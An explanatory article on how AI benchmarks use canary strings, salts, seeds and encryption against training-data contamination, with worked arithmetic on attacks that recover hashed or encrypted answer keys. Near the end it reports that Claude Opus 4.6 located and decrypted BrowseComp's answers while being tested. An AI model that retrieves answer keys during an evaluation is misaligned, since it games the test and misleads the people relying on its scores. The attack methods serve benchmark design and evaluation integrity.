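# Shared Canary Strings, Salts and Seeds in AI Benchmarks: Answer Tables and Contamination Checks

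## What salts, canary strings and seeds do

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare artificial intelligence models. Many benchmarks contain random values. A canary string is a random string that marks the benchmark's files as test material. A salt is a random value that a program adds to a text before computing a fingerprint of it, and a seed is the number from which a program generates test questions. Often all the questions in a benchmark share one value. Password security has a firm rule against giving all of a website's users the same salt, because an attacker could then compute a single table and use it against every user. Benchmarks that share one value look similar, but whether they have the same weakness depends on what the value does.

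### Hashes and tables

The fingerprint of a text is called its hash, and a hash function is the procedure that computes it. Computing a hash is easy. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for logging in, require that it be infeasible to find a text that gives a chosen hash, or to find two texts with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always turns "password" into the same 64 hexadecimal digits, beginning 5e884898, on any computer. It turns "passwords" into an unrelated hash.

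Hashes let a system check passwords without storing them. Early versions of the Unix operating system kept the actual passwords in a protected file. Such files can leak. Morris and Thompson's *Password Security* (1979) describes a leak on an MIT system in the early 1960s, when a software error swapped two administrators' temporary files and the computer printed the password file on every terminal at login. Unix later switched to storing only a scrambled form, or hash, of each password. At login, the system scrambles what the user types and compares the two results.

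Suppose Ana and Ben both chose "password" and Chloe chose "pebble". The site's file holds three hashes, two of them identical. An attacker who copies the file cannot reverse the hashes, but can hash each word in a list and compare the result with all three. This is called a dictionary attack. On the machine Morris and Thompson used, each guess took about 1.25 milliseconds, so a 250,000-word dictionary took about five minutes. Checking each guess against a whole file of passwords took essentially no longer than checking it against one. The dictionary search alone recovered about a third of a collection of 3,289 real passwords.

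The attacker can also do the hashing before stealing anything, storing every word next to its hash in a precomputed table sorted by hash. When a stolen file arrives, the attacker looks up the entry that begins 5e884898 and finds "password" for Ana, Ben, and anyone who chose the same password on another site with the same hash function. The attacker hashes each word only once and then needs one lookup per password.

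Complete tables soon become too large to store, and a rainbow table compresses them. It needs a reduction function, which turns any hash into a candidate password. Suppose a chain starts with "sunset", whose hash is 9f3a. The reduction function turns 9f3a into "pebble", whose hash is 41c0, and turns 41c0 into "garnet". The attacker stores only the two ends of the chain, "sunset" and "garnet". If 41c0 later turns up in a stolen file, the attacker reduces it to "garnet", finds "garnet" among the stored endpoints, and recomputes the chain from "sunset" until 41c0 appears. The word just before it, "pebble", is the password. Real chains have thousands of steps.

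Martin Hellman introduced chains of this kind in 1980. When two of his chains reached the same word, they merged and covered the same passwords from there on. Oechslin's *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* uses a different reduction function at each step, so that chains merge only if they meet at the same position. Oechslin tested the method on an old Windows scheme with about 137 billion possible hashes for alphanumeric passwords, which alone would fill about 1.1 terabytes. His data fitted on two CD-ROMs and was enough to crack 99.9% of the passwords, in 13.6 seconds each. The attack was possible because Windows scrambled the same fixed text for every user and added nothing that differed between accounts.

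### Why a salt defeats the table

If the site now gives Ana the salt x7q2 and Ben the salt m41k, it hashes "x7q2password" for Ana and "m41kpassword" for Ben, and stores each salt in plain text beside its hash. The two hashes no longer match, so an attacker can't see from them that both users picked the same word. Neither hash is in the attacker's table, because the table holds hashes of words without salts.

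The attacker can read the salts. Knowing that Ana's is x7q2, the attacker can hash "x7q2apple", "x7q2banana" and the rest of the dictionary until something matches. But this recovers only Ana's password, and to find Ben's the attacker must hash the dictionary again with m41k. A salt stops the attacker from reusing one computation for several passwords. It works just as well when everybody can see it, provided the attacker could not predict it early enough to build the table in advance. NIST defines a salt as "a non-secret value". Morris and Thompson kept theirs, a 12-bit number with 4,096 possible values, in the open password file. NIST now requires at least 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion values.

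If the site gives x7q2 to everyone, most of this protection is gone. The old table of bare words is still useless, but the attacker can build a new one with x7q2 in front of every word, and it will work against every account on the site. MITRE's *CWE-759*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, therefore tells programmers to generate a new random salt for each password and never to use one salt for all. (The entry's own sample of corrected code has a fixed placeholder where the salt belongs. A programmer who copied it as it stands would make exactly this mistake.)

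Salts do not protect a weak password if the attacker wants only that one, as Morris and Thompson pointed out and MITRE repeats. The remedy is a deliberately slow hash function, which makes each guess take longer. A site can also mix in a value that, unlike a salt, it keeps secret. The IETF's *Password Storage* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, calls this a pepper, and an earlier version, Whited's *draft-ietf-kitten-password-storage* (2021), allows one pepper for many passwords. A pepper can be shared in this way because it works by being secret, whereas a salt has to be different each time.

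A salt is different from a nonce, though people sometimes confuse the two. A nonce is a value that a system must use only once in a cryptographic operation; NIST says it "is never repeated with the same key". For example, a server might send a new number at each login and ask the user's device to combine it with a secret. A recorded reply would not work at a later login because the number would be different. A nonce need not be random, and a simple counter can be enough. A salt is reused every time the same user logs in. If two accounts receive the same salt by chance, an attacker only saves some work on those two accounts, whereas repeating a nonce can remove the protection entirely. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of AI agents, includes nonce reuse among the flaws planted in its cryptography tasks.

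### Contamination and canary strings

An item is one benchmark question together with its reference answer. When items or their answers get into a model's training data, the benchmark is contaminated for that model, and a high score may reflect memory more than ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) gave leakage into training data and faulty tests as the two reasons for dropping this widely used programming benchmark.

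Some researchers use the word "contamination" more broadly. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five types. The first, direct contamination, means that the training data contains the benchmark's items and labels. The second and third occur when a model has trained on the documents used to write the items, or on later news that reveals the outcome of a forecasting question. In the fourth, the model knows a question's template so well that it can answer a new example without reasoning. In the fifth, it finds the answers during the test, for instance on the web. A canary string in the benchmark's files can help only with direct contamination. For example, if a medical question is based on a published case report, the report doesn't contain the canary.

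Canary strings are named after the caged canaries that miners took underground, which passed out when carbon monoxide built up. Making Science Public's *Canaries all the way down* (2026) traces the metaphor through computer security, where programmers had borrowed it for other warning devices. A benchmark's canary is usually a long random string that appears nowhere else, and it has two uses.

One use of a canary string is filtering. A developer who assembles training data searches every document for the string and removes the documents that contain it. This works only if whoever copies the benchmark items to another website also copies the string, and if the developer runs the filter. Many benchmarks have no canary string. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, has one, but *Excess Separability* (2026) lists ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU as prominent benchmarks without one.

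The other use of a canary string is to test a finished model. An outsider can ask the model to recite the string, or measure whether the model assigns it a higher probability than decoys, which are unpublished random strings of the same form. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so if a model recites one correctly, the string was almost certainly in its training data. The benchmark items may not have been, since people also quote canary strings when discussing benchmarks.

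A canary string is better evidence of a leak when it is more random. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate when they make decisions about people, puts the same 28-character token on every item of its private set. It searches submitted outputs for the token and counts near misses, with up to about four wrong characters, as matches. But 22 of the characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and hyphens, and only the last six are random-looking digits. A model that guessed the readable part and made up the six digits would get at least two of them right, and so trigger the check, about one time in twenty. The token is also in the public repository, so a model can learn it without any leak of the private items.

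Anyone who opens a file with a canary string in it can still read the questions and answers in plain text.

### Hashed and encrypted answers

Some benchmarks hide their answers. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes publishing questions on dangerous subjects with only the hashes of their answers, using each question as the salt for its own answer. Anyone can then hash a model's answer with the same salt and check whether the result matches the published hash. As with passwords, this protects an answer only if it is hard to guess. Anyone can find the answer to a yes-or-no question by hashing both options.

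AgentFairBench published a shortened SHA-256 hash of every private item before accepting entries, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody swapped the items. Guessing is much less of a worry here, because each item is a paragraph of several dozen words and an attacker would have to guess it exactly.

Encryption, unlike hashing, can be reversed by anyone who has the key. The public data file for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard questions for agents that search the web, contains encrypted entries. Each entry includes the canary "used for encryption and decryption", according to the documentation of Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, a ready-made version of the test. Because the key is in the data file, anyone who runs the accompanying code can read everything. The encryption prevents accidental exposure. A program that copies web pages for training data picks up scrambled text, and a search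 engine has no readable question to match.

### Seeds

A pseudo-random generator produces a sequence of numbers that looks random but is determined entirely by its starting value, the seed. Benchmark designers use such generators to write items automatically. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a problem generator as a function that takes a seed and a set of parameters, such as the length of a list, and returns a problem. Its version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks between pegs, has enough possible settings to give more than 10^18 different problems, too many for any model to have memorised them all.

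The same seed, though, always gives the same problem. In *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), which generates imitation research repositories and asks questions about them, a seed fixes the files, the questions and the correct answers, although exact copies also require the same software versions and hardware. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a generator of trade-data tasks in which the task and the seed exactly determine the true set of records. Designers want this repeatability so that others can rerun the test and check the scoring. But if both the program and the seed are published, anyone can generate the answers, so TeamBench releases seeds 0 to 2 with the benchmark and keeps others private.

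A seed meant to hide something must be secret, unlike a salt, and must come from a set too large to search. Morris and Thompson describe a computer centre that assigned its users random eight-character passwords. Trying every such string would have taken 112 years, but the password generator had only 32,768 possible seeds. A friendly user tried them all in about a minute and found every password.

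A benchmark can use both salts and seeds. *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark about electrical power systems, generates its simulated measurements from a default seed of 7 and mixes in a separate salt for each device. Without the salts, the same seed would produce the same calendar of events for different types of device. The salts do not keep the data secret, because anyone with the program and the seed can regenerate the data.

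### Four jobs for a random value

| Job | What is hidden | From whom | Who can still get the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on plain text (canary string) | Nothing | Nobody | Anyone who opens the file |
| Salt for hashed answers | The answers; the questions stay readable | People who cannot guess the answers | Anyone who guesses right and checks the hash |
| Key for encrypted answers | Whatever the designers encrypted | People and programs without the key | Anyone with the key, which may be in the same file |
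| Seed for generated items | The items and their answers, while the seed is secret | People who do not know the seed | Anyone with the seed and the program |

An answer table is a precomputed list that maps hashes, questions or seeds to answers, so that people can look answers up instead of working them out. Building one is worthwhile when the answers are hidden or laborious to obtain, and when one round of computation serves many lookups. The site-wide salt met both conditions. A canary string on plain text does not meet the first, because the answers are already readable. For the other jobs, it is less obvious whether sharing one value across items makes an answer table worthwhile.

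## The arithmetic of answer tables under shared and separate salts

Among the ways benchmarks use random values, hashed answers are the most similar to a password file. Counting hashes is therefore mostly enough to tell whether a shared salt makes an answer table worthwhile.

### One pass through the list or many

Suppose a benchmark has N items with hashed answers, and an attacker has a list of D candidates that includes every correct answer. The list might be the standard names of 10,000 chemicals. If all the items share one salt, the attacker hashes each candidate once, which takes D hashes, and looks for the results among the N published hashes. If each item has its own salt, the attacker has to hash the whole list again for every item, which takes N × D hashes. In general, the attacker needs D hashes for each different salt.

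This count ignores the tiny amount of work needed to compare hashes. In *Cracking stats*, a mailing-list message, Sontheimer (2021) reported running the password-cracking program John the Ripper on 100 hashes that shared one salt. Each second, it computed about 1.49 billion hashes and tested about 149 billion combinations of a guess and a target, because it compared each hash with all 100 targets.

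An attacker can stop working on an item once its answer turns up. With separate salts, this halves the average work to about N × D / 2. Stopping early hardly helps with a shared salt, because the last of the N answers usually turns up near the end of the list. Separate salts therefore multiply the work by about N/2 for an attacker who wants every answer.

Farshim and Tessaro proved in *Password Hashing and Preprocessing* that a cleverer order of guessing could not do much better, treating the hash function as a random function. Suppose each answer is equally likely to be any of the D candidates, independently of the others. After T hashes, the probability that the attacker has all N answers is at most (T/D)^N without salts or with one shared salt. With distinct salts, it is at most (eT/(N × D))^N, where e is about 2.718. When N is large, the second bound stays close to zero until T reaches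 N × D / e, or about 37% of N × D.

Real answers are not equally likely or independent, so the general form of the bound uses the probability of the single most likely answer key. If one item asks for a compound and the next asks for its main ingredient, an attacker who finds the first answer has nearly found the second, even if the two items have different salts.

Random salts occasionally coincide, but this is a minor problem compared with deliberately using one salt for everything. Farshim and Tessaro bound the probability that any two of N salts are equal by N²/K, where K is the number of possible salts. For 1,000 items and the 32-bit minimum that NIST sets for passwords, the bound is about 1 in 4,300, and one coincidence saves the attacker only one pass out of 1,000. Even with the 12-bit salts of early Unix, 1,000 items would have about 887 different salts, saving the attacker only about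 a ninth of the work.

### When items have different candidates

A chemistry question and a history question rarely have the same plausible answers. With a shared salt, the attacker hashes each distinct candidate once, even if it appears on several items' lists. With separate salts, the attacker hashes every item's list in full, so the number of hashes is the sum of the lists' lengths. Separate salts therefore multiply the number of hashes by the average number of lists on which a candidate appears.

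A benchmark might have 1,000 items in ten subjects, with 100 items and a common list of 10,000 candidate answers in each subject, and no overlap between the lists. An attacker would have to compute 100,000 hashes if all the items shared a salt, and 10 million if each had its own. The shared salt reduces the work by a factor of 100. The factor would be 1,000 if all the items had the same candidate list, and a shared salt would save nothing if no candidate appeared on more than one item's list.

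For multiple-choice questions, how much work a shared salt saves an attacker depends on what the publisher hashes. If the publisher hashes the letter of the correct option, every item has the same four candidates, A to D, so with a shared salt the attacker can recover the whole answer key with four hashes. If the publisher hashes the full text of the correct option, and no option appears in two items, the attacker needs 4,000 hashes for 1,000 items with either kind of salt.

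### Equal answers, equal hashes

A shared salt also reveals which items have the same answer, because their hashes are identical. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* explains that salts should differ so that several accounts do not end up with the same hashed password. In Farshim and Tessaro's formal model, the attacker is likewise told which password-salt pairs match, without having to work it out.

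For a benchmark with four answer letters, this pattern can reveal every answer without the attacker computing any hashes. The 1,000 items fall into four groups, one for each letter. An attacker who knows the answer to one easy question in each group knows all 1,000 answers. An attacker who is sure of none can run a model that gets 60% of the items right and take its most frequent answer in each group. In the group whose answer is B, about 60% of the model's answers will be B, so B will be the most frequent. A slow hash function doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only compares hashes that the publisher has already computed.

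### Hashmarks

The protocol for Bricman's hashmarks has four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes every answer with a slow hash function, using the question as the salt, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they are confident about, leave the rest blank, and hash their answers in the same way.
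3. The auditor drops questions that too few experts answered, and questions on which the experts' hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer can then put the questions to a model, hash the model's answers and count the matches.

The experts never send the auditor a readable answer. The third step works because hashing the same answer with the same salt gives the same string. Each expert uses the question as the salt, so two experts who agree on its answer produce the same hash. If each expert had added a private random salt, the auditor could not have compared their answers.

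Even a small difference in spelling produces an unrelated hash, so Bricman asks for answers that are "obscure, yet unambiguous", such as the standard name of a chemical. These requirements conflict because an answer is unambiguous when there is an agreed way to write it, and for many subjects somebody has already compiled the agreed names into a list. An attacker can use that list as a dictionary for many items, and separate salts matter most in that case.

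Bricman also uses the question as the salt to defend against rainbow tables. A question is a slightly weaker salt than a random number because an attacker may be able to predict it. If two hashmarks contain the same question in the same words, one table works for both. The experts could prevent this by agreeing on a random value for each question and adding it to the salt.

Computing in advance helps an attacker less against a benchmark than against passwords, though. A website can make its users change their passwords after a leak, so a thief needs to work quickly. A benchmark's answers stay correct for years, so an attacker cares about the total amount of work rather than speed.

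### What the attack costs

Bricman suggests making each guess slow with Argon2id, a password-hashing function that needs a lot of memory, set to 128 rehashings and 100 MiB. At these settings, according to Bricman, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash per minute. The table shows how long one core would take to try every candidate for 1,000 items, if all the items have the same candidates.

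| Candidates | Shared salt | Separate salts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 2 minutes | 33 hours |
| 4 (answer letters) | 4 minutes | 2.8 days |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 69 days |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 19 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 1,900 years |

With 10,000 candidates, recovering the whole answer key takes one core about a week if the salt is shared and 19 years if the salts are separate. The work is easy to divide, so 1,000 cores would reduce the 19 years to seven days. If an hour on one core costs five cents, the answer key costs about $8 with a shared salt and about $8,300 with separate ones. The higher price would put off a curious student, but probably not a company whose reputation depends on the benchmark. The attack has to succeed only once, because whoever recovers the answers can post them.

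One hash per minute may also be too optimistic for the defender. *RFC 9106*, the Argon2 specification by Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, gives example timings equivalent to filling about one to two GiB of memory per second on each core. At that rate, filling 100 MiB 128 times would take 6 to 13 seconds. The attack would then take two to four years instead of 19 with separate salts, and 17 to 35 hours with a shared salt. The ratio between the two times would not change.

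With a fast hash function, neither a shared salt nor separate salts would help much. At the 1.49 billion hashes per second in Sontheimer's run, hashing all 10 million combinations of item and candidate would take about 7 milliseconds.

A publisher can slow the hash function only so much, because honest users have to run it too. At about one minute per hash, scoring one model on 1,000 items takes 1,000 hashes, or about 17 hours on one core. An attacker testing 10,000 candidate answers does 10,000 times as much work as the honest user if each item has its own salt, but only ten times as much if all items share one, however slow the function is.

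Bricman also suggests adding less sensitive questions as false leads to waste attackers' effort. Each false lead makes the attacker go through the list again if it has its own salt, but adds no work if all items share one. False leads also make scores harder to interpret. In Bricman's example, 10% of the questions in a hashmark are truly dangerous, so a model could score 90% and miss all of them.

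### Guesses ranked by a language model

Bricman admits a weakness that salts do not address. A language model that usually gets a question wrong on the first attempt may produce the right answer within 100 attempts. An attacker can therefore hash candidate answers in order of the probability the model assigns to them, starting with the highest.

Suppose the correct answer is among the model's top 100 guesses for 600 of the 1,000 items. With separate salts, the attacker recovers those 600 answers with at most 100,000 hashes, which take 69 days on one core, compared with 19 years for the full lists. Ranking also makes the lists differ more from item to item. If the questions are varied enough that the top-100 lists do not overlap, an attacker needs the same 100,000 hashes with a shared salt, so separate salts add no protection.

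Bricman replies that a hashmark needs only to make the attack hard enough that people look for the knowledge elsewhere. Bricman also argues that a model which finds the answer in 100 attempts already had the knowledge to some degree, but adds that nobody would say this of a program that tries every possible string. This second argument seems right about what the model knows, but the danger remains. A list of 100 guesses about a dangerous procedure is much less useful than one confirmed answer, and an attacker can use the published hash to confirm which guess is correct. Bricman concedes that this confirmation could be valuable to "bad actors".

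### Small answer spaces

With four answer letters, separate salts lengthen the attack from 4 minutes to under 3 days. The attacker can skip the fourth letter whenever the first three fail, which cuts the maximum to about two days. To make this attack take 19 years, the publisher would need a hash function that takes about 42 hours per guess, and an honest user would then need almost five years to score one model.

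Numerical answers have a similar problem. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of calculations that hospital physicists make, accepts any number within 0.5% to 2% of the reference answer, depending on the type of calculation. A slightly different number has a different hash, so a publisher would have to round such answers before hashing them. Three significant figures and a known power of ten leave 900 possibilities, and hashing them all with a shared salt takes 15 hours on one core. With separate salts, 1,000 items take 1.7 years on one core, or less than a day on 1,000 cores.

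One way to enlarge a small answer space is to hash several answers together. *A First Step Towards Content Protecting Plagiarism Detection* (2020) does this to compare the reference lists of confidential documents. The number of published papers is finite, so an attacker could guess the hash of a single reference, and the method therefore hashes combinations of several. Bricman considers a similar scheme for benchmarks, in which the combined answers to one batch of questions produce the key that decrypts the next batch.

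Ten four-option answers hashed as a block have 4^10, or about a million, combinations. At one hash per minute, trying them all takes two years per block. But a model with nine correct answers out of ten gets the same result as a model with none.

A good model also makes the search much shorter, so blocks protect multiple-choice answers only from attackers without one. If the model answers each item correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its first guess at a block of ten answers is right 35% of the time. There are 30 ways to change exactly one of the ten answers, and trying these as well raises the attacker's chance to 74%. That takes 31 hashes, or about half an hour.

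### Why a plain canary is not a salt

Suppose a benchmark file contains a canary string, the question "Which element has the symbol W?" and the answer "tungsten", all in plain text. An attacker can read the answer without computing any hashes, whether 1,000 items share one canary or each item has its own. Nothing in the file was computed from the canary and the answer together, so the attacker has nothing to invert, and an answer table would save no calculation.

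Checking a proposed answer against a hashed answer key requires the salt, because the salt is needed to compute the hash. If the publisher loses the salts, nobody can use the key to check answers. Deleting the canary strings from a plain-text file, by contrast, leaves every question and answer readable.

A single web search for a shared canary can turn up many copies of the benchmark, which gives an attacker a kind of lookup. But searching for the text of a question can find them too, and the answers in those copies are readable in any case. The comparison with passwords is relevant only when a program uses the canary to compute something, for example as the decryption key in BrowseComp.

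### Secret keys and open verification

A secret key protects answers with few possible values, such as yes or no, as well as it protects those with many. If the publisher computes each hash from the key, the question and the answer, nobody without the key can test a guess. In password storage, such a key is called a pepper. NIST considers brute-force attacks impractical as long as the key stays secret, and Argon2 has an optional input for one.

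All the items can share the key as long as each item's question also goes into its hash. Otherwise equal answers would have equal hashes, and the items of a multiple-choice test would again fall into four groups.

The drawback is that outsiders can no longer score a model themselves. Checking a model's answer is the same operation as checking an attacker's guess, so a publisher cannot allow one without the other. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, criticizes hidden answers in general for limiting independent verification and making researchers rely on a central evaluator.

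MedPhysBench is an example of this trade. Nusrat generates its 1,200 test items from a 32-byte secret key. Anyone can run the public development items, but only the holder of the key can score a model on the test items. Nusrat has published a SHA-256 hash that fixes the test items' parameters, so a later substitution would be detectable. Nusrat can also generate a new test set from a new key if the current one leaks. Every item carries a canary string, which does not help keep the answers secret.

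A central evaluator still reveals some information with every score. Bricman discusses schemes that disclose only the number of correct answers, and notes that an attacker can change one answer and see whether the total falls. With four options per item, at most two such changes are needed to identify the correct answer. If the first change raises the score, the new answer is correct, and if it lowers the score, the original answer was correct. If the score stays the same, trying one of the two remaining options shows which is correct. An attacker could recover 1,000 answers this way in about 2,000 submissions, or in fewer by changing several answers at once. With a limit of one submission a week, 2,000 submissions would take 38 years. NIST similarly requires a limit on failed login attempts.

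A publisher who wants to prove later that the answers were fixed from the start can use a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a commitment scheme as a function of a message and a random value. The resulting commitment must reveal nothing about the message, and opening it as two different messages must be infeasible. Unlike a salt, the random value stays secret until the publisher opens the commitment. Outsiders can then check the answer key against the commitment, but they cannot use the commitment to score models before it is opened.

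Using the same secret random value for every item would be a serious mistake, because opening one item would reveal the value and let an attacker test guesses for all the others. With four answer letters, the attacker could recover the rest of the answer key by computing four hashes. With a separate random value for each item, the publisher can open one item and keep the others hidden.

### Later designs

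Later proposals try to avoid publishing hashes that people can test guesses against. *P4Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, publishes the problems and keeps the answers private. A model's provider submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that an answer is correct without disclosing it, and anyone can verify the proof. The researchers tested the method on Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true, and on the discrete logarithm problem from cryptography.

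For both tasks, a program can check an answer using only the question, so the publisher does not need to release the reference answer in any form. Most factual questions do not have this property. For example, no calculation on the question "Which element has the symbol W?" can confirm "tungsten". The proofs also establish only that the provider has a correct answer, which could have come from an ordinary solver program instead of the model. Hashmarks allow the same kind of misreporting.

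The method in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) lets an evaluator test a developer's model without either side showing the other its prompts or weights. The prompts and weights travel over encrypted connections into a hardware enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, and the test runs there. An outside attacker has no published hash to test guesses against. People who want to repeat the test still need the evaluator's cooperation.

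*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes the reverse of a hashmark, publishing the answers in plain text and hiding the questions. One or more existing models convert each question into an internal numerical representation, and the publisher releases only the part of it that another model needs to produce an answer. The authors argue that developers cannot train on this form, and that a readable answer is of little use without its question. In 2023, Bricman had considered disguising questions but noted that if a model can still respond to a disguised question, people might be able to use a model to translate it back.

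## What published benchmarks do with their canary strings

Benchmarks usually attach canary strings to readable files, and many have copied part of their string from the same source. BrowseComp and its derivatives instead encrypt their items and use the canary as the key.

### The BIG-bench string

BIG-bench introduced canary strings to AI benchmarks in 2022. Its team wanted every task and every discussion of the benchmark to contain the same hexadecimal string, so that developers could keep that text out of their training data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, other benchmarks then created their own strings, many of which included the BIG-bench string.

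Suppose the BIG-bench string were 7f3c91 and a small geography benchmark used 7f3c91-geo-88d2. A developer who removes every document containing 7f3c91 also removes the geography benchmark, even if they have never heard of it. If the geography benchmark used an unrelated string, each developer would have to add that string to their list to remove it. The post gives this as the reason for reusing the BIG-bench string.

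Sharing a canary is useful, unlike sharing a salt, because one search covers more files. But a model that outputs only 7f3c91 could have learned it from any of these benchmarks or from a blog post about them.

The post reports that Google filters out documents that contain the text of known benchmark questions, rather than filtering by the canary string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this method is stronger because it catches questions even in documents without a canary, but adds that they would use both methods if it were up to them.

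The post's author thinks a content filter is weaker than a string filter. It can miss benchmarks that Google never thought to include, blog posts in which a model reasons through test problems, and conversations between ornithologists about the answer to a hummingbird question. The overlooked benchmarks are the best example, since a shared string helps most with benchmarks that few people know. The ornithologists are a poor example because they are unlikely to paste a canary string into their conversation, so a string filter would miss it too.

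The canary did not prevent contamination of BIG-bench itself. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's finding that the benchmark was too compromised to use. The finding does not show whether the filter was never run on the data or missed copies without the string.

### Encrypting the items and publishing the key

Jacovi and colleagues proposed that researchers encrypt their test data and publish the key beside it. What they call a "public key" is an ordinary password that everyone can see, not a key from public-key cryptography. They suggest a password-protected zip file as a simple way to do this. Compression without a password is not enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically.

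Jacovi and colleagues assume that model developers want clean test data and will not cheat, and that contamination happens because crawlers collect whatever they find. Under those assumptions, publishing the key makes sense, because encryption only has to make the text useless to a program that copies it without looking for a key.

The usual alternative was a leaderboard that kept the answers hidden, which takes time and money to run. Researchers also tended to avoid it. For five randomly chosen datasets with leaderboards, the authors found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had cited the dataset but tested on its public development questions instead of submitting results.

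Jacovi and colleagues also recommend a "no derivatives" licence, which lets people share the encrypted file but not a decrypted version. They want researchers to stop printing example questions in papers, because people copy them from one project to the next.

Encryption doesn't protect the questions during a test, however. To evaluate a commercial model through its owner's interface, a researcher has to send the questions in readable form, normally without the benchmark file's canary, and the owner may keep them for training. Jacovi and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to send test data to such models until the owners offer a way to exclude it from training.

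### A criterion for good benchmarks

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, with 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each. A benchmark can meet one criterion by putting a globally unique identifier, such as a canary string, in its main public code and in all public prompt or data files, or by encrypting its test files and publishing the key. It gets 15 points if it does either consistently, 10 if it leaves out some files, and 5 if it only acknowledges the risk of contamination.

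Only a few of the 24 benchmarks had adopted either practice. One was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The criterion belongs to a group about implementation, the stage of development where the benchmarks scored lowest, averaging 6.2 points out of 15.

The criterion gives equal credit for canary strings and encryption, which are very different protections. A canary string works only if a developer filters for it, whereas encryption works against a simple crawler even if the developer has never heard of the benchmark. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark designers cannot make model developers use canary strings.

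A "globally unique" string also need not be unique to each item, so a benchmark that puts one string on 10,000 questions can get full marks. This is reasonable for filtering, since a developer needs to search for only one string.

### The canary as a key in BrowseComp

BrowseComp resembles the 2023 proposal, except that it uses its canary string as the key. Flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* points out that each row of the public file contains an encrypted question, an encrypted answer and the canary that decrypts them.

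A canary string that also serves as an encryption key has to be public, because developers can filter for it only if they know it. The encryption therefore cannot keep out anyone who looks for the key.

It is unclear whether BrowseComp's 1,266 rows share one canary. Inspect Evals describes a canary in each entry without specifying whether the values differ, and the layout allows either. Inconclusive evidence suggests that some of the derivatives use one value each. flyingpenguin writes that BrowseComp-ZH, MM-BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus copy the scheme and publish their "canary constants" in their documentation. The file history of *MMBrowseComp*, a version with images, includes a change labelled "update canary string", in the singular.

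Using separate values for each row would still leave some key reuse. The question and answer in a row share the same key, and according to flyingpenguin, the cipher repeats a short key along the whole text, so a long question reuses it several times.

### What a reused key reveals

Suppose a publisher encrypts two answers, COPPER and SILVER, with the secret random key QMXBTK. Each letter of the key sets how many places to move the letter in the same position of the answer forward through the alphabet, returning to A after Z. A means no places, B means one, and so on. COPPER becomes SAMQXB and SILVER becomes IUIWXB.

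Someone without the key can see that both results end in XB, so the two answers must end in the same two letters. They can also subtract one result from the other, letter by letter. Because the publisher added the same key to both answers, the key cancels out, leaving only the difference between the answers.

The outsider can use that difference to check guesses. If the first answer were BRONZE, the second would be RLKTZE, which is nonsense. If the first were COPPER, the second would be SILVER. Two sensible words are unlikely to appear by accident, so both are probably right. Someone who already knows one answer can work out the key and decrypt everything else the publisher encrypted with it.

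If the publisher uses a new random key for each answer, this attack fails. Every six-letter word is then equally compatible with SAMQXB, and an attacker who learns the first answer learns nothing about the second.

One secret key can also safely encrypt many messages when it is combined with random initialization vectors. An initialization vector is a kind of nonce that makes two identical answers look different after encryption, and it can be public, like a salt. BrowseComp-V3's *BCV3 Decryption Guide* gives one passphrase for the whole dataset, with random initialization vectors stored beside the encrypted text.

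### Why the choice matters little when the key is public

These precautions don't protect the answers from someone who has the key. Anyone with the BrowseComp file has it, because it is in the same row as the encrypted text, so they have no reason to compare encrypted texts or guess at words. Decrypting the 1,266 questions and 1,266 answers takes 2,532 operations whether BrowseComp has one key or a different key for each row.

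Separate salts help protect hashed answers because an attacker has to repeat the guesses for every item. With a published key, an attacker doesn't need to guess, so using a separate key for each item doesn't add that work.

BrowseComp's encryption still keeps readable answers from simple crawlers, so a model trained on the encrypted file might learn the canary without seeing any readable questions. If a model recites the canary, that would therefore be weaker evidence of contamination for BrowseComp than for a plain-text benchmark.

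flyingpenguin calls the design obfuscation and considers it a serious mistake. The description is fair, since the encryption stops nobody who is willing to look in the next column. But it is a mistake only if the designers meant to stop such people, and Jacovi and colleagues had recommended a published key specifically for use against crawlers.

Their method has held up better than their assumptions. In 2023 they were concerned with crawlers and honest developers, and did not consider a test-taker that could browse the web and write programs. Claude Opus 4.6 later found and decrypted BrowseComp's answers while taking the test, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*.

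### How readable answers could reach training data

Encryption protects the publisher's copy of a benchmark, but people who decrypt it can post the decrypted text elsewhere. The answers could then reach a model's training data in five steps, and the evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

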